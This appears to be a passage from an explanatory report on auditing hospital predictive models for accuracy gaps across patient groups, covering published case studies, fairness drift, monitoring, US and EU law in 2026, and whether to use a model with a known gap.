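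The rule should cover such uncertain results. The hospital might delay the launch, have clinicians read the records of the women whose deaths the model failed to predict, and test the model on more patients. If the whole interval were above 10 points, the hospital could recalibrate the model, lower the threshold for everyone, or reject the model for that use. If the whole interval were below 10 points, the hospital could launch the model and keep monitoring it.

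If an accuracy gap shrinks when the hospital compares patients of the same age, age may help explain the gap, but the affected patients still miss out on care. A separate threshold for each racial group might narrow the gap, but the hospital would need legal advice before treating patients differently by race.

### Results from models in use

About 65% of US hospitals use predictive models from developers of electronic health record software or from other vendors, according to survey data cited by UC Davis Health. Hospitals often have little evidence about how these models perform for different patient groups. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* notes that most early-warning scores in use were never tested in important subgroups.

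Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the Deterioration Index, a model that warns staff when a patient may be getting worse. It is made by Epic, a large health-record software company. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Byrd et al., 2023) tested it in eight Midwestern hospitals because Epic did not report its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. The study's bias measures were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

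Researchers have published subgroup results for at least one ICU mortality model in use. Sarkar and colleagues found that APACHE IVa, which hospitals use to benchmark their performance, overestimated risk more for Black patients than for White patients. However, they tested the model on old records and did not study how staff responded to its scores. For psychiatric readmission, the published subgroup results appear to cover only research models, not models that wards use.

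Most evidence about the effects on care comes from other models. Four reviews show different ways a model that looks acceptable overall can leave some patients out.

#### Outreach at UC Davis Health

UC Davis Health in California built a model to predict which patients would have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit within a year. Staff review the records of high-scoring patients and call those who might benefit from extra help. Gupta and colleagues compared the model's predictions with outcomes for 114,311 patients. The table shows the results for unplanned hospital stays.

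| Group | Share of hospitalized patients flagged | FPR | Flagged patients later hospitalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 51% | 10% | 34% |
| White | 39% | 7% | 20% |
| Hispanic | 35% | 5% | 25% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 30% | 4% | 21% |
| Least healthy quarter of neighborhoods | 46% | 10% | 26% |
| Healthiest quarter of neighborhoods | 27% | 4% | 18% |

The model overestimated risk for everyone because the team had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. It overestimated less for Black and Hispanic patients, whose odds of hospitalization were roughly 14% higher than those of White patients with the same score, so ranking patients by score for outreach places them too low. The model still flagged a larger share of the Black patients who later needed hospital care, because more of them had high scores.

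Accounts differ on what the hospital did next. UC Davis Health reports in a news article that the team identified the ideal threshold to reduce underprediction. In the research article, Gupta and colleagues write that they kept the existing threshold, which the hospital had chosen to suit the number of outreach staff. Changing the threshold would have altered who got a call, but not the predicted risks.

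The team changed how staff collect data and contact patients, for example by calling at different times of the month. The article doesn't report whether these changes reduced hospital stays or narrowed any gap. Its analysis also excludes 21.6% of patients because their records lacked a risk score, gender, race or neighborhood data.

#### An early-warning system

CHARTwatch predicts death or transfer to intensive care for patients on general medical wards. A large academic hospital introduced it in late 2020 with a standard plan for responding to high-risk alerts. Evaluators then compared patients before and after the launch.

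Sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighborhood, but the oldest patients had more false alarms. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, but no subgroup had a significant change after correction for multiple comparisons. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes for the fall in deaths, particularly during a pandemic.

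The largest change was among homeless patients. The share with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while other patients had no significant change. The standard plan may have prompted conversations that staff had neglected. But the figures don't show what the patients wanted or how doctors presented the choice, so a hospital with similar results should read some of the notes before calling the change an improvement.

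The hospital lacked reliable data on race and used neighborhood data instead, so the evaluation can't show that the alerts were equally accurate for Black and White patients.

#### Patients without a score

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center created a model that identifies patients with more than a 30% risk of death within 90 days. *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes* used it to find seriously ill patients, including ICU patients, in 21 hospitals.

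Piscitello, Schell and Schenker studied a large academic hospital that used such scores to encourage doctors to document goals-of-care conversations. They compared 3,643 patients with high scores to 10,067 who had no score because the model had too little data. Of the patients without a score, 29% were non-White, compared with 13% of those with high scores, and 22% had Medicaid, compared with 9%.

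Among patients matched on severity of illness, those with a high score had 2.1 times the odds of a documented conversation compared with those without a score. If 20% of the patients without scores had a documented conversation, about 34% of those with high scores would have had one. Some of the difference may have another cause. Patients with little data may be new to the hospital, and doctors may find these conversations harder with people they don't know.

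An audit of the model's predictions would leave out patients without a score, so error rates could be equal across groups even if unscored patients were overlooked more often in some groups. A hospital can avoid missing them by giving staff another way to identify seriously ill patients, such as a daily review of everyone without a score.

#### Hispanic men at Stanford

Stanford considered two models for prompting conversations about future care, its own and Epic's End-of-Life Index. Lu (2022) reports that Epic's model underestimated mortality for Hispanic men, which could reduce their access to good end-of-life care. A comparison by sex or ethnicity alone might have missed this underestimate.

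The comparison used clinicians' opinions about who would die within a year, not actual deaths. If clinicians overestimated Hispanic men's risk, an accurate model would appear to underestimate it. Lu also warns that race and ethnicity in medical records are often wrong.

### Why one audit is not enough

A model's accuracy gaps can change as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call this fairness drift. They trained random forests on 2013 surgical records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on nearly 1.6 million operations.

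The researchers also tested versions that they updated when needed. A program monitored calibration for all patients together. When calibration worsened, the program chose between keeping the model and making one of three corrections to its predicted risks, based on recent patients. The mortality model needed two updates in ten years, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
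|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for pneumonia, Black and White patients | Widened | Accuracy improved for both, but the gap remained |
| Accuracy for readmission, women and men | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Accuracy for death, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy for pneumonia, women and men | Widened | No clear effect |
| Calibration for pneumonia, women and men | Narrowed because predictions for men got worse | Stayed near its original size because predictions for men improved |

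The last row shows why a hospital should check each group's results as well as the gap between groups. Calibration became more equal without updates, but no patient benefited. The gap was larger with updates, although men got better predictions.

Accuracy is misleading here too. In the first test, the readmission model was 9.6 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of readmissions it identified was 13.8 points lower for women. Women had fewer readmissions, and the model produced fewer false alarms for them. Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. About 91% of the operations were on men, so the results for women are less certain.

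A single hospital has too few deaths to check every group each quarter. An ICU with 2,000 stays a year and 10% mortality would have about 22 deaths among women in a quarter. If the model's false negative rate for women were 40%, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points with a quarter of data and about 10 with a full year. The hospital could monitor missing data, average scores and the number of flags every month, and compare error rates between groups using the latest 12 months of data. It should also repeat the audit after any update to the model or the hospital's record software.

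Successful treatment complicates these checks. Suppose 100 patients would die without extra care, and the model flags 60 of them. If doctors save 15 of the flagged patients, 85 will die, 40 of them unflagged. The measured FNR will be 47% instead of 40%, and the 15 survivors will count as false alarms.

If doctors respond promptly to flags for men but slowly to flags for women, only the men's FNR will appear to rise. The model would then seem to have become worse for men, although women were getting worse care. To detect this, the hospital should record who received the planned review or visit, how quickly it happened, and how patients fared in each group. It can use the results from the period when staff could not see the scores as a baseline.

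### The law in December 2026

#### Discrimination law in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule (45 CFR 92.210) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools." Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these tools include paper flowcharts as well as software, so the rule covers both a neural network and a simple readmission score.

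Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The benchmark LSTM for ICU mortality has no such inputs, so this duty would not apply to it, but the general ban on discrimination still would.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concern gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list section 92.210 among them and states that the other provisions remain in force.

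A later change makes the rule's effect on racial gaps less certain. On July 23, 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin. The old regulations also prohibited conduct with a discriminatory effect, even if it had no discriminatory purpose, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

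Most performance gaps are unintended. The July rule did not remove section 92.210, but HHS may be less likely to act against a hospital over an unintended racial gap, because Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI. The change does not apply to sex discrimination, for which Section 1557 relies on Title IX.

#### Software rules in the United States

HHS also certifies health-record software. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* notes that federal rules had begun to require more transparency about the predictive models in this software. But Yesil (2026) reports in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that HHS has loosened certification, which lowers developers' costs and leaves hospitals to work out how to vet AI themselves. A hospital that wants error rates by group should ask for them in its contract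 with the vendor.

A hospital can't assume that the Food and Drug Administration has examined a model for accuracy gaps. The agency regulates some prediction software as a medical device, but other software is exempt and doesn't need its review. Federal law exempts software that supports a health professional's decision if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A doctor can check the points in a simple score by hand, but can't easily check how an LSTM reached its prediction. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images or signals.

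#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and will require organizations that use the systems to monitor them and assign people to oversee them. A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already regulated under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. In December 2026, a hospital therefore can't rely on these requirements to ensure that a developer has tested a mortality model for bias, although existing medical device and data protection laws still apply.

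### Should a hospital use a model with a known gap?

Whether the model is worth using depends on what happens without it. For example, a hospital might measure how many of the patients who died had received an early review from a senior doctor.

| Early reviews per 100 deaths | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 40 | 40 |
| With the model | 65 | 50 |

The model creates a 15-point gap where there was none, but both groups do better. If the hospital withholds the model to keep the groups equal, 25 patients in group A and 10 in group B lose a review. Current practice may also be unequal, as in the Toronto assessments of violence risk. In that case, the model could improve care for the worse-off group even if it has a gap of its own.

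People who would withhold the model can answer that a hospital seldom has such a table. It may know how many deaths the model would flag in each group but not how many patients staff already identify. It may also have too few deaths in a small group to tell whether the model helps. Early use then exposes that group to a risk the hospital has not measured, and the pressure to fix the model falls once it is part of daily work.

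Limited staff time makes this objection stronger. If doctors spend their time on flagged patients and stop checking others, reviews in group B could fall from 40 to 35 per 100 deaths. Group B would then be worse off, even though the model's error rates had not changed. The comparison with current practice therefore has to count the care patients receive as well as the flags, and include the harm from false alarms.

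A model that improves care for every group is worth using despite an accuracy gap between groups, provided the hospital keeps checking it. If there is too little evidence for a small group, the hospital can limit the risk by using flags only to add care and never using a low score to cancel a review or follow-up visit. An ICU flag that prompts an extra review could be used this way. A psychiatric readmission score used to keep patients on the ward longer would need much stronger evidence, because current models predict readmission poorly and a patient can lose days of freedom to a false alarm.
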